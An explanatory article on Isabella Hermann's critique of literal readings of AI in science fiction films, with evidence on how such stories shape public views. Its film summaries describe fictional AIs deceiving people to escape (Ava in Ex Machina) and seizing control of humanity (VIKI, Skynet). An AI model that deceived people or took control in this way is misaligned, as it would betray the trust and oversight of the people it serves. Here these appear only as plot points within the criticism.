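# Isabella Hermann's "Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors"

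## What was Hermann responding to?

The German political scientist Isabella Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that the robots and thinking computers of popular science fiction serve the drama and stand for human concerns, such as slavery, exclusion or unaccountable power. Anyone who takes them as depictions of real artificial intelligence (AI) misunderstands the technology. She thinks this misleads the public and policy makers and draws attention away from the ways governments and companies already use AI on people, such as scoring, nudging and surveillance.

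The article appeared in the Open Forum section of *AI & Society*, which received the manuscript on 13 February 2021, accepted it on 23 September and published it online on 5 October. The print version followed in volume 38 (2023), pages 319–329, so some writers cite the article as 2021 and others as 2023. Hermann uses 2023 in her essay on universities, *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024).

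Hermann came to the subject from international relations. According to *Isabella Hermann*, her profile in the Speakerinnen directory of women speakers, she studied political science in Munich, worked on her doctorate in Frankfurt from 2009 to 2014, and then worked at a political foundation and a consultancy. From 2018 to 2021 she coordinated a research group on responsibility for AI at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, so she was working on the ethics of real systems while she wrote about film robots. In 2021 she became programme director of the Present Futures Forum at the Technical University of Berlin, the affiliation she gives in the article.

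Her later work has stayed with science fiction and become more hopeful. She published a German introduction to the genre, *Science-Fiction zur Einführung*, in 2023 and a book on "anti-dystopias" in 2025. Sönnichsen (2026), in a review of *Zukunft ohne Angst*, explains that these stories start from catastrophe but do not present decline as inevitable. Since March 2026 she has been an associate researcher in Berlin. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Isabella Hermann*, she studies how desirable futures from science fiction literature can help a democratic digital transformation, a political use of fiction that her complaint never ruled out.

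### The research on AI narratives

Hermann was responding to a new line of research on *AI narratives*, which are stories, fictional or not, that feature intelligent machines. Scholars study how these stories influence developers, the public and policy makers. Between May 2017 and May 2018, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops on such stories. More than 150 experts took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is the Royal Society's report on the workshops.

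The Royal Society defines AI narratives broadly. They include novels and films, but also newspaper reports and science communication, and the machines in them can be robots, androids, cyborgs or ancient automata. The oldest example is in Homer's *Iliad*, where the smith god Hephaestus makes golden attendants that can think and speak. The Royal Society holds that all these portrayals together influence how people research, receive and regulate AI.

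The workshop participants worried about the gap between the stories and the technology. Stories of a machine-made paradise raise expectations that developers cannot meet, and the public loses confidence when the technology falls short. Nuclear power set a precedent. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people still cited the promise as an example of hype decades later. Stories of murderous robots can distract from less dramatic existing problems, such as bias in automated decisions or the loss of privacy, and can scare governments into regulating the wrong thing. Policy makers may believe the stories themselves, or they may only respond to voters who do. The Royal Society's press release for the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (11 December 2018), contrasted the Terminator, the killer robot of Western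 cinema, with Doraemon, the robot cat whom Japanese audiences know as a friend.

The evidence for this influence was modest. The Royal Society presents its text as a summary of workshop discussions, not a systematic review. It lists a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers and a proper study of how the media cover AI as future work.

Two members of the project team, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then tried to put the stories in order. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), an article in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they sorted about 300 works into four hopes, each with a fear attached. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, summarise the scheme:

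| Hope | What AI would bring | Fear | How the hope goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | much longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity | people become more machine than human |
| Ease | freedom from drudgery | Obsolescence | people lose their work |
| Gratification | pleasure and perfect company | Alienation | people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance | new means of defence | Uprising | the machines turn on their makers |

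The scheme assumes that each story is about machines and how they might help or harm us. Cave and Dihal also concluded that because such stories are influential, they should "broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann singles out this conclusion and disputes it.

### Where she agrees and where she does not

Hermann agrees that people who set out to inform the public about AI should portray it accurately, but she rejects that demand for fiction. A science fiction film is a drama for a human audience, and its machines can do whatever the plot requires. Insisting on accuracy would deprive the genre of much of its metaphorical meaning and its makers of some of their artistic freedom. It would also give novelists and directors a duty that, in her view, belongs to politicians, scientists and science communicators.

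Hermann is stricter about science communication than the people she is responding to. The Royal Society suggests that communicators can use well-known AI stories as "recognisable hooks" for better information, and points to *Rise of the Machines*, a series of short documentaries by Beth Singler, a member of the project team. One of Hermann's two bad examples is the last film in that series, in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to talk its way out of a laboratory. She thinks this is acceptable in a thriller, but that it gives a cliché to viewers who came to learn about machine consciousness.

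Hermann and the Royal Society are closer on fiction than her wording suggests. She says the AI narratives approach treats stories as a serious representation of real AI, "like foresight or technology assessment". Yet the Royal Society acknowledges that films need embodied characters and that storytelling favours "human actors enacting human dramas", and it calls control over public narratives neither achievable nor desirable. It mostly asks for a wider range of stories by a wider range of people. It even reads the fear of domination by a cleverer machine metaphorically, suggesting that it may echo the way colonisers claimed superior intelligence to justify their rule.

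A researcher can also study how *The Terminator* affects its viewers without believing that it forecasts anything. Hermann's objection therefore applies fully to Cave and Dihal's call for realism, but only partly to the wider research. She also needs that research, because her warning about policy makers has force only if stories do influence them. She claims only that if AI narratives have such influence, taking them literally can mislead.

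### How the argument grew

Hermann had the pieces of her argument before she took up the AI narratives research. *Boundaries and Otherness in Science Fiction* (Hermann, 2018), published in the journal *Text Matters* that November, examines borders and outsiders in four films, none of which centres on AI. Hermann finds that people carry their conflicts over borders into every imagined future. In *Code 46* a world state has abolished national frontiers, but the authorities use people's genes to decide where they may travel. In *District 9* an alien ship breaks down over Johannesburg in 1982. The South Africans put the passengers in a camp, which decays into a ghetto, and a quarter of a century later a private company prepares to move them 200 kilometres out of town. Hermann reads the aliens as a metaphor for excluded people everywhere, and their treatment as apartheid with a new victim. Her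 later account of humanoid AI is very nearly the same, with robots in place of the aliens.

In the same article, though, she also says science fiction lets us "play through future challenges that might really happen" and can inspire policy makers to write better rules.

A month later she sounded less sure of that. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, published her short essay *Terminator won't save us* online on 20 December 2018. Hermann begins by asking whether science fiction films have already played through the major issues of AI, so that we could simply learn from them, and answers "Unfortunately not". The emphasis has moved, although the two texts do not flatly contradict each other, since the first deals with politics and the second with a particular technology.

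The essay starts from an everyday misunderstanding about AI. Aya Jaff, a German programmer who works with machine learning, had told a panel that people imagine Hollywood robots when they hear about her job, although she writes software for very specific tasks. Hermann says films make AI "almighty, magical or mystical" for the sake of their stories. Real AI is a tool that people use to translate, recruit staff and detect cancer, and its dangers differ from those in films. Her example is American predictive policing, where software trained on old police data directs officers back to the groups they suspected before, mostly African Americans.

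From this she concluded that Germany needed programmers from more varied backgrounds, an informed public and "bold policy and smart regulation" that would protect minorities. She called the government's AI strategy a promising starting point, although she thought the country could spend a lot more money on it. In this first version of the argument, she argued for regulation and against German anxieties that she thought got in its way. The Royal Society had released its report nine days earlier, but none of the essay's three footnotes refers to it.

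Hermann made the connection in November 2020 in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, a one-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had published Cave and Dihal's article the year before. She describes "science-fictional AI" as part of a larger body of AI narratives that shape research, public acceptance and political decisions. She then discusses a few films in that context, reading their robots as metaphors for women and enslaved people.

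### What the 2021 article added

The longer article turns these remarks into a general claim about reading. *Science-fictional AI* is Hermann's term for AI as it appears in science fiction, including robots, androids and computer systems. A *literal reading* treats the machine as a picture or forecast of real technology, while a *metaphorical reading* treats it as a figure for something human or social. Both apply to the same works. For example, Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, wins his personal freedom in court. His case raises the question of whether we will one day owe robots rights if we read it literally, but as a metaphor he stands for anyone who has had to fight for acceptance as an equal.

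It is less clear how sharply the two readings exclude each other. In her 2023 introduction to the genre, Hermann places the possible and the metaphorical on a continuum. She borrows the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson's idea of a three-dimensional picture, in which a story shows a possible future and an image of the present at once. In *Zwischen Metapher und Möglichkeit*, the literary scholar Niels Penke (2024) finds the continuum hard to follow, because Hermann's own descriptions mostly treat the two as alternatives. He prefers to speak of two poles, although he sees no contradiction between them.

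The article also distinguishes AI as a *dramatic means* from AI as a metaphor, which the 2018 essay had conflated. As a dramatic means, AI can have whatever abilities the plot needs, whether or not it is a metaphor for anything. Hermann now calls the harm *sociotechnical blindness*, a term Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio coined in 2017 for overlooking the people and institutions that make and run an AI system. Viewers who come to believe in machines with a will of their own are liable to this blindness, since they stop asking whose interests the machine serves. The conclusion still mentions regulation, in half a sentence, but no longer praises Germany's strategy.

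Most of the new theory comes from literary studies. *Novum* is the critic Darko Suvin's word for the invented but rationally explained novelty that sets a science fiction world apart from ours. One example is the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, who is built to love a human mother. He has to make sense within the story, but nobody needs to be able to build him. Suvin accepted forecasting as a secondary function of science fiction and warned of confusion if readers forget that it is secondary. Hermann quotes the warning with approval, so she does not entirely rule out the literal reading.

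A novum that many works repeat becomes a *trope*, a recurring figure or device that overuse can turn into a cliché. Hermann thinks AI as a whole has become a trope, with smaller tropes around it, such as the mad scientist. Nathan, the inventor in *Ex Machina* who builds women in a remote laboratory and loses control of one, is a typical example.

The tropes in turn belong to the *mega-text*, the shared stock of references and meanings that all science fiction works have built up and that experienced readers draw on. For example, the filmmakers behind *Ex Machina* took care that its robot, Ava, should not resemble the metal robot of *Metropolis* or the golden C-3PO of *Star Wars*. Viewers who know those two robots see the difference and can ask what it means. The critic Damien Broderick calls such people "native speakers" of the genre. Other viewers see a machine that looks like a woman and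 wants to escape, and Hermann fears that they will take the story literally.

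## How does the article interpret AI in films?

AI in popular films is usually a humanoid robot or an all-powerful computer, which Hermann attributes to the demands of drama. She follows the German scholars Ingo Irsigler and Dominik Orth in roughly dividing AI films into two plots. In one, a machine with a body tries to become more human, and in the other, a computer system tries to rule humanity. In both plots, she looks first at the machine's role in the drama and then at what it stands for.

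### AI as a dramatic means

If the characters in a film cannot tell a robot from a person, the director has to cast a person, whatever the budget. Human actors play the robot boy in *A.I.* and the theme-park robots of *Westworld*, and a human actress voices the operating system in *Her*, so the audience responds to a human face or voice. The makers of *Ex Machina* relied on this response because viewers had to understand that Ava was a robot and then forget it, just as the man who tests her does. Visual effects made her body look mechanical enough for the story. Hermann points out that the effects artists were serving the plot and had no working design that engineers could follow.

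The film scholar J. P. Telotte uses the term "cinematic science" for the technical work that makes invented images look real. Sonny, the robot hero of *I, Robot*, was far beyond the robotics of 2004, but that year's computer animation could depict him. Spectacle also helps to explain the wars between people and machines in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, since audiences go to blockbusters partly to see destruction.

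A machine can play almost any role, whether enemy, victim or hero. Hermann quotes the director Willi Kubica, who told a panel in Berlin in 2019 that an AI that learns is "the perfect thing to have for a story", because a character should learn something over the course of the story. Real AI does learn from data, so Kubica's reason suggests that AI in drama is a little less independent of the real technology than Hermann suggests.

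### AI as a metaphor

Hermann interprets most humanoid robots in films as she does Data, as stand-ins for people whom others do not accept as equals. The replicants of *Blade Runner*, for example, are artificial workers whose lives show what extreme capitalism does to people. History supports this reading. In a podcast on Podchaser, David Gunkel, a philosopher who writes about robot rights, traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and to a Czech term for a worker or slave labourer. The robots in that play already have human masters and rebel against them.

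All-powerful computer systems stand for structures that nobody can hold to account, and for how helpless a person can feel before them. Examples are Skynet, the network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the machines that govern the *Matrix*. Filmmakers often add echoes of colonialism or totalitarian states. The structure can also be an organisation. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, blames a fault on human error, and Hermann quotes Steven Shorrock's suggestion that HAL resembles an organisation that cannot admit its flaws.

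In a footnote, Hermann reverses the comparison, using a novel without machines to think about real AI. The court in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, whose workings the accused man never understands, can stand for a black-box AI, a system whose decisions outsiders cannot follow. *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) develops a similar idea at length and proposes *The Trial* instead of *Frankenstein* as a model for generative AI. On that model, control is less a struggle over who dominates whom, and generative AI gives people more choices while reducing their influence over meaning.

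Many AI films also repeat a plot much older than computers, in which someone makes a living creature and loses control of it. In Jewish legend the golem, an artificial servant, often escapes its makers. Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein stitches a monster together from dead bodies, and it kills his family and friends. Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, named the fear of such creations the *Frankenstein complex*. The Greek myth of Pygmalion ends more happily, with a sculptor's beloved statue of a woman coming to life and marrying him. Despina Kakoudaki, who wrote *Anatomy of a Robot*, told American University (2014) that the obsession with artificial people goes back to ancient origin stories.

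Hermann takes the age of the motif as a sign that AI films express an old desire and an old anxiety, whatever engineers can do at the time. This persuasively explains where the fear comes from, but the legends cannot settle whether anyone should fear real AI.

### *Ex Machina* and *Her*

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2015), Nathan runs Bluebook, a company much like Google or Facebook. He brings Caleb, a shy employee, to his remote house to judge how human the robot Ava seems. Unlike the judge in an ordinary Turing test, Caleb knows from the start that he is dealing with a machine, and the question is whether this will stop mattering to him. Ava makes him fall in love with her, deceives both men and escapes.

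Hermann dismisses most of the science in *Ex Machina* because the film doesn't explain how Ava's brain works or how she moves so naturally, and because no lone inventor could build her in secret in a remote house. Murray Shanahan, the professor of robotics who advised Garland, liked that viewers could spend the rest of the evening arguing about whether Ava is conscious. Hermann finds such arguments philosophically interesting but thinks they don't help people recognize the software that already manipulates them unseen.

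Hermann's one concession is that Nathan's method of training Ava, on the records of human behaviour that Bluebook has collected, is "quite plausible". She agrees that an AI that learns from large amounts of human interaction might end up manipulating people. She has to read the film literally to concede this. Companies have since trained chatbots on huge amounts of human writing, so this part of the film has aged better than the blue brain.

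Read as a metaphor, Ava represents a woman. Nathan designs female robots for his own pleasure, as Pygmalion carved his statue. Most critics agree that the film begins as a story about the objectification of women, but they disagree about how it develops. Hermann contrasts two reviews from 2015. Angela Watercutter complained in *Wired* that the only female lead exists to arouse the male lead and that men can switch her off. On this view, the film's lesson is that a clever woman gets what she wants by playing the femme fatale, so the film reinforces the sexism it depicts. Kyle Buchanan in *Vulture* found its treatment of gender "bracingly modern and even poignant", because Ava enters a world built by men, where her value depends on how they respond to her.

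*Her* (2013) has a gentler hero, a lonely man who falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a woman's voice. She outgrows him and leaves. Leigh Alexander, another critic whom Hermann quotes, saw the same ending in both films, with the female AI outsmarting the men who thought they owned her.

Hermann says that on any of these views, the films concern gender and sexism in the present, and neither film addresses the pressing challenges of AI. She doesn't choose between the views, and for her purposes she may not need to, but she also offers no way to tell a good metaphorical reading from a bad one. Someone who takes Ava as a forecast can turn out to be wrong, but it is much harder to say what would count against reading her as a metaphor for women's emancipation, or for their humiliation.

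### *A.I.* and the rights of robots

Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) takes place in the twenty-second century, when people live alongside humanlike robots called Mechas. A company builds David, a robot boy who loves whoever "imprints" him. A couple whose own son is in a coma take him home. When the son unexpectedly recovers, the two boys do not get on, and the mother abandons David in a wood. David knows the story of Pinocchio, so he goes looking for the Blue Fairy, hoping she will make him a real boy so he can win back his mother's love. On the way, he is captured by a crowd that destroys discarded robots for entertainment. Two thousand years later, humanity is extinct, and highly advanced Mechas create a copy of his mother, who loves him for one day.

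Hermann does not see this as an example of the Frankenstein complex, because the Mechas neither outsmart nor threaten people. The humans are the ones who fail. The arena scene stands for people's cruelty to each other, and the Mechas who eventually rescue David are more ethical than their makers were. David suffers from a child's fear of abandonment, a recurring theme in Spielberg's films. Hermann places him in the tradition of nineteenth-century melodrama, in which the hero suffers greatly before he is redeemed.

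According to Hermann, the literary scholar Seo-Young Chu interprets the film differently, as easing the way for robot rights. Hermann rejects this interpretation, mainly because of the effects she thinks a debate about robot rights has in the real world. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, which then seemed to have more rights than Saudi women. Developers choose to make machines look human, usually for economic reasons, and owners can use machines that convincingly simulate feelings to manipulate people.

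Sympathy for machines also draws attention away from the people who make AI work. Many of them live in the Global South, where they prepare data for low pay or review violent material that harms them psychologically. Hermann cites Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2010 that robot rights distract from human rights, and quotes Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who in 2020 said the robot rights debate was about "first world problems".

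These are good reasons to care more about the workers, but they do not show that *A.I.* is about something other than robots. In the opening scene, a colleague asks David's inventor what responsibility a person would have towards a robot that loved them, and it would be odd to call that question irrelevant to the film. Hermann also assumes, without evidence about audiences, that concern for robots competes with concern for people. It is just as plausible that concern for robots encourages concern for people. The arena scene can teach viewers about human cruelty, as she thinks it can, only if they extend their pity for the robots to people.

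### *I, Robot* and Asimov's laws

Alex Proyas's *I, Robot* (2004) is set in 2035, when robot servants are everywhere. Del Spooner, a Black detective who distrusts robots, investigates a scientist's death and suspects Sonny, an unusual robot of the new NS-5 series. The real culprit is VIKI, the robot maker's central computer, which has concluded that humanity cannot look after itself and uses the other NS-5s to seize control.

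Hermann interprets the robots in *I, Robot* as slaves and the film as a reflection on oppression in a profit-driven economy. Race complicates this reading because the NS-5 robots are white, which may refer to White people. One critic, Brayton, sees the reconciliation between the robot Sonny and the detective Spooner as a "parable of white antiracism". The robots then represent both enslaved people and White people, and Spooner, who is prejudiced against them, is Black.

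Cave and Dihal argued in 2020 that white machines help to erase people of colour from imagined futures. Hermann's plainer explanation is that the film industry has long excluded them from its casts. Actors of many backgrounds play the robots in newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans*, and she thinks this change has more to do with the film industry than with technology.

VIKI's reasoning comes from Asimov's laws of robotics. The original three forbid a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, require it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and require it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. A later "zeroth law" extends the first from individuals to humanity. VIKI observes that people wage wars and poison the planet, and decides to sacrifice some of them for the rest. Following the philosopher Christopher Grau, Hermann reads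 this as a criticism of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall outcome. The criticism applies when utilitarians stop caring what happens to individuals.

Hermann warns against using Asimov's laws of robotics to build ethical machines, because he invented them to produce plots, and the plots depend on the laws going wrong. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) also calls the laws "merely a narrative device" and notes that in most of Asimov's robot stories, no one could predict what happens from the laws alone. It also reports that a robot charter at Chiba University in Japan and another in Korea refer to the laws. Such borrowing worries Hermann, who would rather discuss the ethics of the people behind the machines. She accepts Asimov's stories as philosophical thought experiments, but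 it is not obvious why their usefulness should end there, since a designer can learn from them that short, sensible rules can lead to trouble.

### Which machines she leaves out

Hermann chose these films because film makes AI visible, large international audiences know them, and Cave and Dihal had already discussed them as AI narratives. She keeps mostly to Western examples because they are the most famous. In a footnote, she says she deliberately left out machines that do not fit her two plots, including the helpful robots of *Interstellar* and the digital pets in a story by Ted Chiang.

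This choice of films is reasonable for an article about what might mislead the general public, but it does not quite match Hermann's own evidence about which AIs are famous. She cites a 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked Germans to name the best-known and most influential AIs in science fiction. The top answers were the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT, Data, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny. Only Sonny appears in the films she discusses at length, and neither R2-D2 nor KITT wants to become human or rule anyone.

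Osawa and colleagues cast a much wider net. With seven members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers and critics, they chose 115 fictional AIs from works that appeared between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 came from novels and only seven from films, while 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Experts scored each machine on features such as consciousness, language, human shape and connection to a network. A statistical procedure then grouped machines with similar scores into four types:

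| Type | Number | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | conscious, speaks well, looks human | Atom in *Astro Boy* |
| Buddy | 26 | conscious, but shaped like a tool or vehicle | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | networked, capable of many tasks | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | inflexible, with little language or awareness | the Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The largest group, the human-type characters, supports Hermann's interpretation. Osawa and colleagues describe most of these characters as "a metaphor for humans" and connect them with racial discrimination and slave labour. This is their own informed judgement, since metaphor was not among the features the experts scored.

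The other 69 machines fit her account less well. Some of the infrastructure systems are tyrants like Skynet, but others are closer to the dangers that she says popular robots obscure. As early as 1970, Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* described an AI in the telephone network that gives people recommendations. In Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, AI systems surveil people, predict what they will do and exploit their reactions to nudge them. Osawa and colleagues recommend *Beatless* for public discussion of who is responsible when such systems make decisions, although Hase co-wrote their study and so is not a neutral judge.

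The team's numbers undercount clichés because the team wanted variety and, where several machines resembled each other, kept the original and left out the copies. Humanoid robots may therefore be much more common in what people watch than in the team's selection. Hermann's account still holds for famous Western films, but it describes science fiction as a whole less well.

For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) interviewed technologists and writers and had almost 100 recent works analysed for themes relevant to near-term policy. Like Hermann, they wanted to look beyond stories about killer robots, but they searched for alternatives in more science fiction.

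### Can a film be about both?

Hermann rejects Chu's interpretation of *A.I.*, but Chu's theory would make it unnecessary to choose between the two readings. In *Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?* (2011), a Rorotoko interview in which she summarised her 2010 book, Chu argues that science fiction represents real things that are too elusive for ordinary realism, such as globalisation or the trauma of war. It does this by making figures of speech real within the story. People say that globalisation "compresses" distance, and in Karen Tei Yamashita's novel *Tropic of Orange* the Tropic of Cancer actually collides with Los Angeles. In the same way, Chu says, a writer makes personification literal whenever a humanoid robot comes to life, so the robot is both a figure of speech and, within the story, a real robot.

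Chu's book treats robot rights as one of five real things that stories refer to, but Canavan (2012), in *Review of Seo-Young Chu's Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?*, thinks the theory fails here. He argues that robots demanding equal rights cannot be what the stories refer to because, unlike globalisation, they do not exist. He concludes that robot stories are allegories of discrimination and exploited labour, which is very close to Hermann's position. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, also objects that Chu's chapter assumes a future with sentient robots.

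Canavan is right that Chu's theory needs a real object and that robot rights are a poor candidate. But it does not follow that imagining robots has only ever been a way of confronting human diversity, as he also claims, because people sometimes write literally about things that do not exist yet. In Gizmodo's *Artificial intelligence isn’t all about you*, a reviewer grants that robot stories were traditionally about people whom society considers expendable, but asks writers to stop using self-aware machines in this way. That request only makes sense if stories can be about the machines themselves.

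Hermann's discussion of *Her* provides the best example of a film that works both as a metaphor and as a depiction of real technology. She observes that companies gave digital assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Cortana a female character to satisfy developers and users, and that Samantha in *Her* follows the same pattern. She calls this sexism "inscribed in factual and fictional technology". Samantha therefore represents what men expect of women, but she also resembles a real product, even if no assistant on sale in 2021 could fall in love. This is hard to reconcile with Hermann's view that *Her* does not address the pressing challenges of AI, because she counts sexism in the design of assistants among them.

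DeFalco (2025), in *Reading Robots*, extends the point to real machines. Engineers often name *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels or *Wall-E* as inspirations for their robots, and somebody chose how every robot looks, sounds and moves. DeFalco therefore proposes interpreting real and fictional robots together. A viewer who wonders why Samantha has a young woman's voice can ask Alexa's makers the same question.

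## Does science fiction mislead people about real AI?

Hermann claims that if AI narratives influence research, public acceptance and regulation, then taking fictional AI literally can mislead people. She doesn't say that science fiction has misled anyone in particular. She takes the premise that AI narratives have this influence from existing research on them and doesn't test it. Her article contains no experiment, no interviews with viewers and no survey of her own.

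The warning's logic is hard to fault, since someone who took Data for a typical product of robotics would be wrong about robotics. But the warning matters in practice only if many people read the films literally, and if doing so changes what they believe about AI or what they want governments to do about it.

### Hermann's own evidence

Hermann quotes *AI in the UK*, a 2018 report by a House of Lords select committee. The committee called AI in popular culture "light-years away" from the more complex and mundane reality. It added that non-specialists "would be forgiven" for picturing a humanoid robot, perhaps a murderous one, or at least a very clever disembodied voice.

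The passage is weak evidence that films mislead policy makers. The committee was comparing films with technology and guessing at what non-specialists picture, and its members, who were policy makers themselves, saw the difference between the two. The newspapers were less careful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, a speech in a later Lords debate, Holmes, a peer who had worked on the 2018 inquiry, recalled that the press had wanted to focus on a line like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee". Editors evidently thought killer robots would attract readers, but that doesn't show the editors believed in such robots.

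A 2019 German survey put the Terminator first among fictional AIs, but it didn't measure views of real AI. The Allensbach Institute, a polling firm, questioned 1,283 people aged 16 and over, according to Yokogawa's *Artificial Intelligence*, a company blog post. The Terminator scored 76 percent, R2-D2 65 percent and KITT 59 percent. According to *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, the question was about the intelligent machines people knew from films, books or comics. The thesis nevertheless treats the result as confirmation that the *Terminator* films shaped public perception of AI. Hermann is more careful and uses the survey only to show which characters are famous.

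In October 2020 the digital industry association Bitkom published another German poll, *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Of the 1,004 people in its representative sample, 20 percent thought that machines would take over the world, and about a quarter expected AI not to work and to disappoint the high hopes for it. One in five is a lot of people, but the figure doesn't show whether they got the idea from the cinema. It is also far below the 76 percent who named the Terminator, so many Germans must know the character without expecting machines to take over.

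Hermann has a stronger case against the two science communication films, because their makers set out to inform people. In Beth Singler's *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), researchers discuss whether machines could become conscious. Between the interviews, scientists in a fictional laboratory test an AI for consciousness, emotions and the will to survive. Hermann suspects that *Ex Machina* inspired these scenes. She quotes a review by Anil Seth, who called *Ghost in the Machine* "a serviceable appetizer" and told readers to leave room for *Ex Machina* as the main course.

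In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), a short drama from *The Guardian*, a company representative, a programmer and an ethicist argue about whether they can program a robot named Günther never to turn evil. Meanwhile Günther, played by an actor with a few robotic features, becomes superintelligent and, like Samantha in *Her*, leaves for a higher form of existence. *The Guardian* presented the film as part of a series on science and emotions in daily life and said it raised important questions about the ethics of AI. Hermann objects that it depicts AI as beyond human control and ignores the risks of systems already in use.

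Hermann's fear that such films convey only clichés is a prediction about viewers, which she doesn't test. *The Guardian* also billed its film as "a superintelligence sci-fi", so viewers should have known it was fiction. Still, one can object to a bad way of teaching without measuring the harm it does, and portraying AI as a child with a mind of his own is an odd way to explain software.

### What experts think the public believes

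Many academics share Hermann's worry. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on online interviews, held in the summer of 2020, with 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences. Asked about the dominant stories of AI, they mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other work of science fiction, followed by HAL 9000. One scientist divided Hollywood's AI into the "Pinocchio story", with Data as the example, and the Terminator scenario, and said both were much more about people than about AI. Hermann reaches a similar conclusion and uses nearly the same pair of plots, which she borrows from Irsigler and Orth.

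Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. Their interviews can't establish this, because the experts they interviewed were describing what they thought other people believed. The experts also accused the big technology companies of overselling AI for profit, which could mislead people who had never watched a robot film.

Experts can misjudge the technology too. One scientist in the study called the idea that AI systems could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", because the systems were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks. ChatGPT, which can write, translate and program, came out about two years later. Whether a film misleads people about AI depends on what AI can do, and that has changed a lot since 2020.

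### Killer robots and public opinion

An experiment on military technology comes closer to testing Hermann's condition. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision, and campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether this tactic works. They published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised them on the website *Good Authority*.

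Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when they gave their opinion on the weapons. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

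Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference to people's attitudes. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if the film questions had come first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

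The link between viewing and opposition could have several causes, since people who dislike the idea of armed machines may also enjoy films about them. The effect of question order is better evidence that the films influence opinion, because it suggests that reminding fans of them affected their answers. But opposing autonomous weapons doesn't mean misunderstanding them, since plenty of people who understand them well want a ban. Young and Carpenter attribute most of the public's opposition to legitimate fears about the weapons.

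Their result also fits poorly with Hermann's fear that films mislead mainly newcomers to the genre. If they did, we would expect to see the effect among casual viewers, but it appeared only among the fans.

People who watch a lot of science fiction sometimes support a technology more rather than fear it. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about two technologies that so far exist only in fiction: uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. Those who watched more science fiction supported both more strongly and were slightly more likely to expect that people would develop the means to make planets habitable. Viewers who became absorbed in the stories were more likely to expect both technologies.

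This looks a little like fans taking the stories literally and treating their inventions as real prospects. However, people who followed science news also supported and expected both technologies, so someone can hold these views without confusing films with facts. The survey also covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the films created the enthusiasm or enthusiasts chose the films.

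### Does it matter if machines sound human?

Hermann's deeper complaint is that human-like machines make viewers forget the people behind them, an effect called sociotechnical blindness. No experiment described here tests this with films, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with words.

The study's 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answered again. Each packet covered either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products, and described them in either human or technical terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

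One of the tasks came close to measuring sociotechnical blindness. Participants read about harms involving AI, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. Readers of the human-sounding packets didn't shift blame to the AI, which they should have done if human language hid the people behind the machine. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of their 13 measures, including all three for responsibility. The result for the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

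Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single session of reading can change some views. Even in this group, how much readers blamed users and developers hardly changed, and the evidence on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

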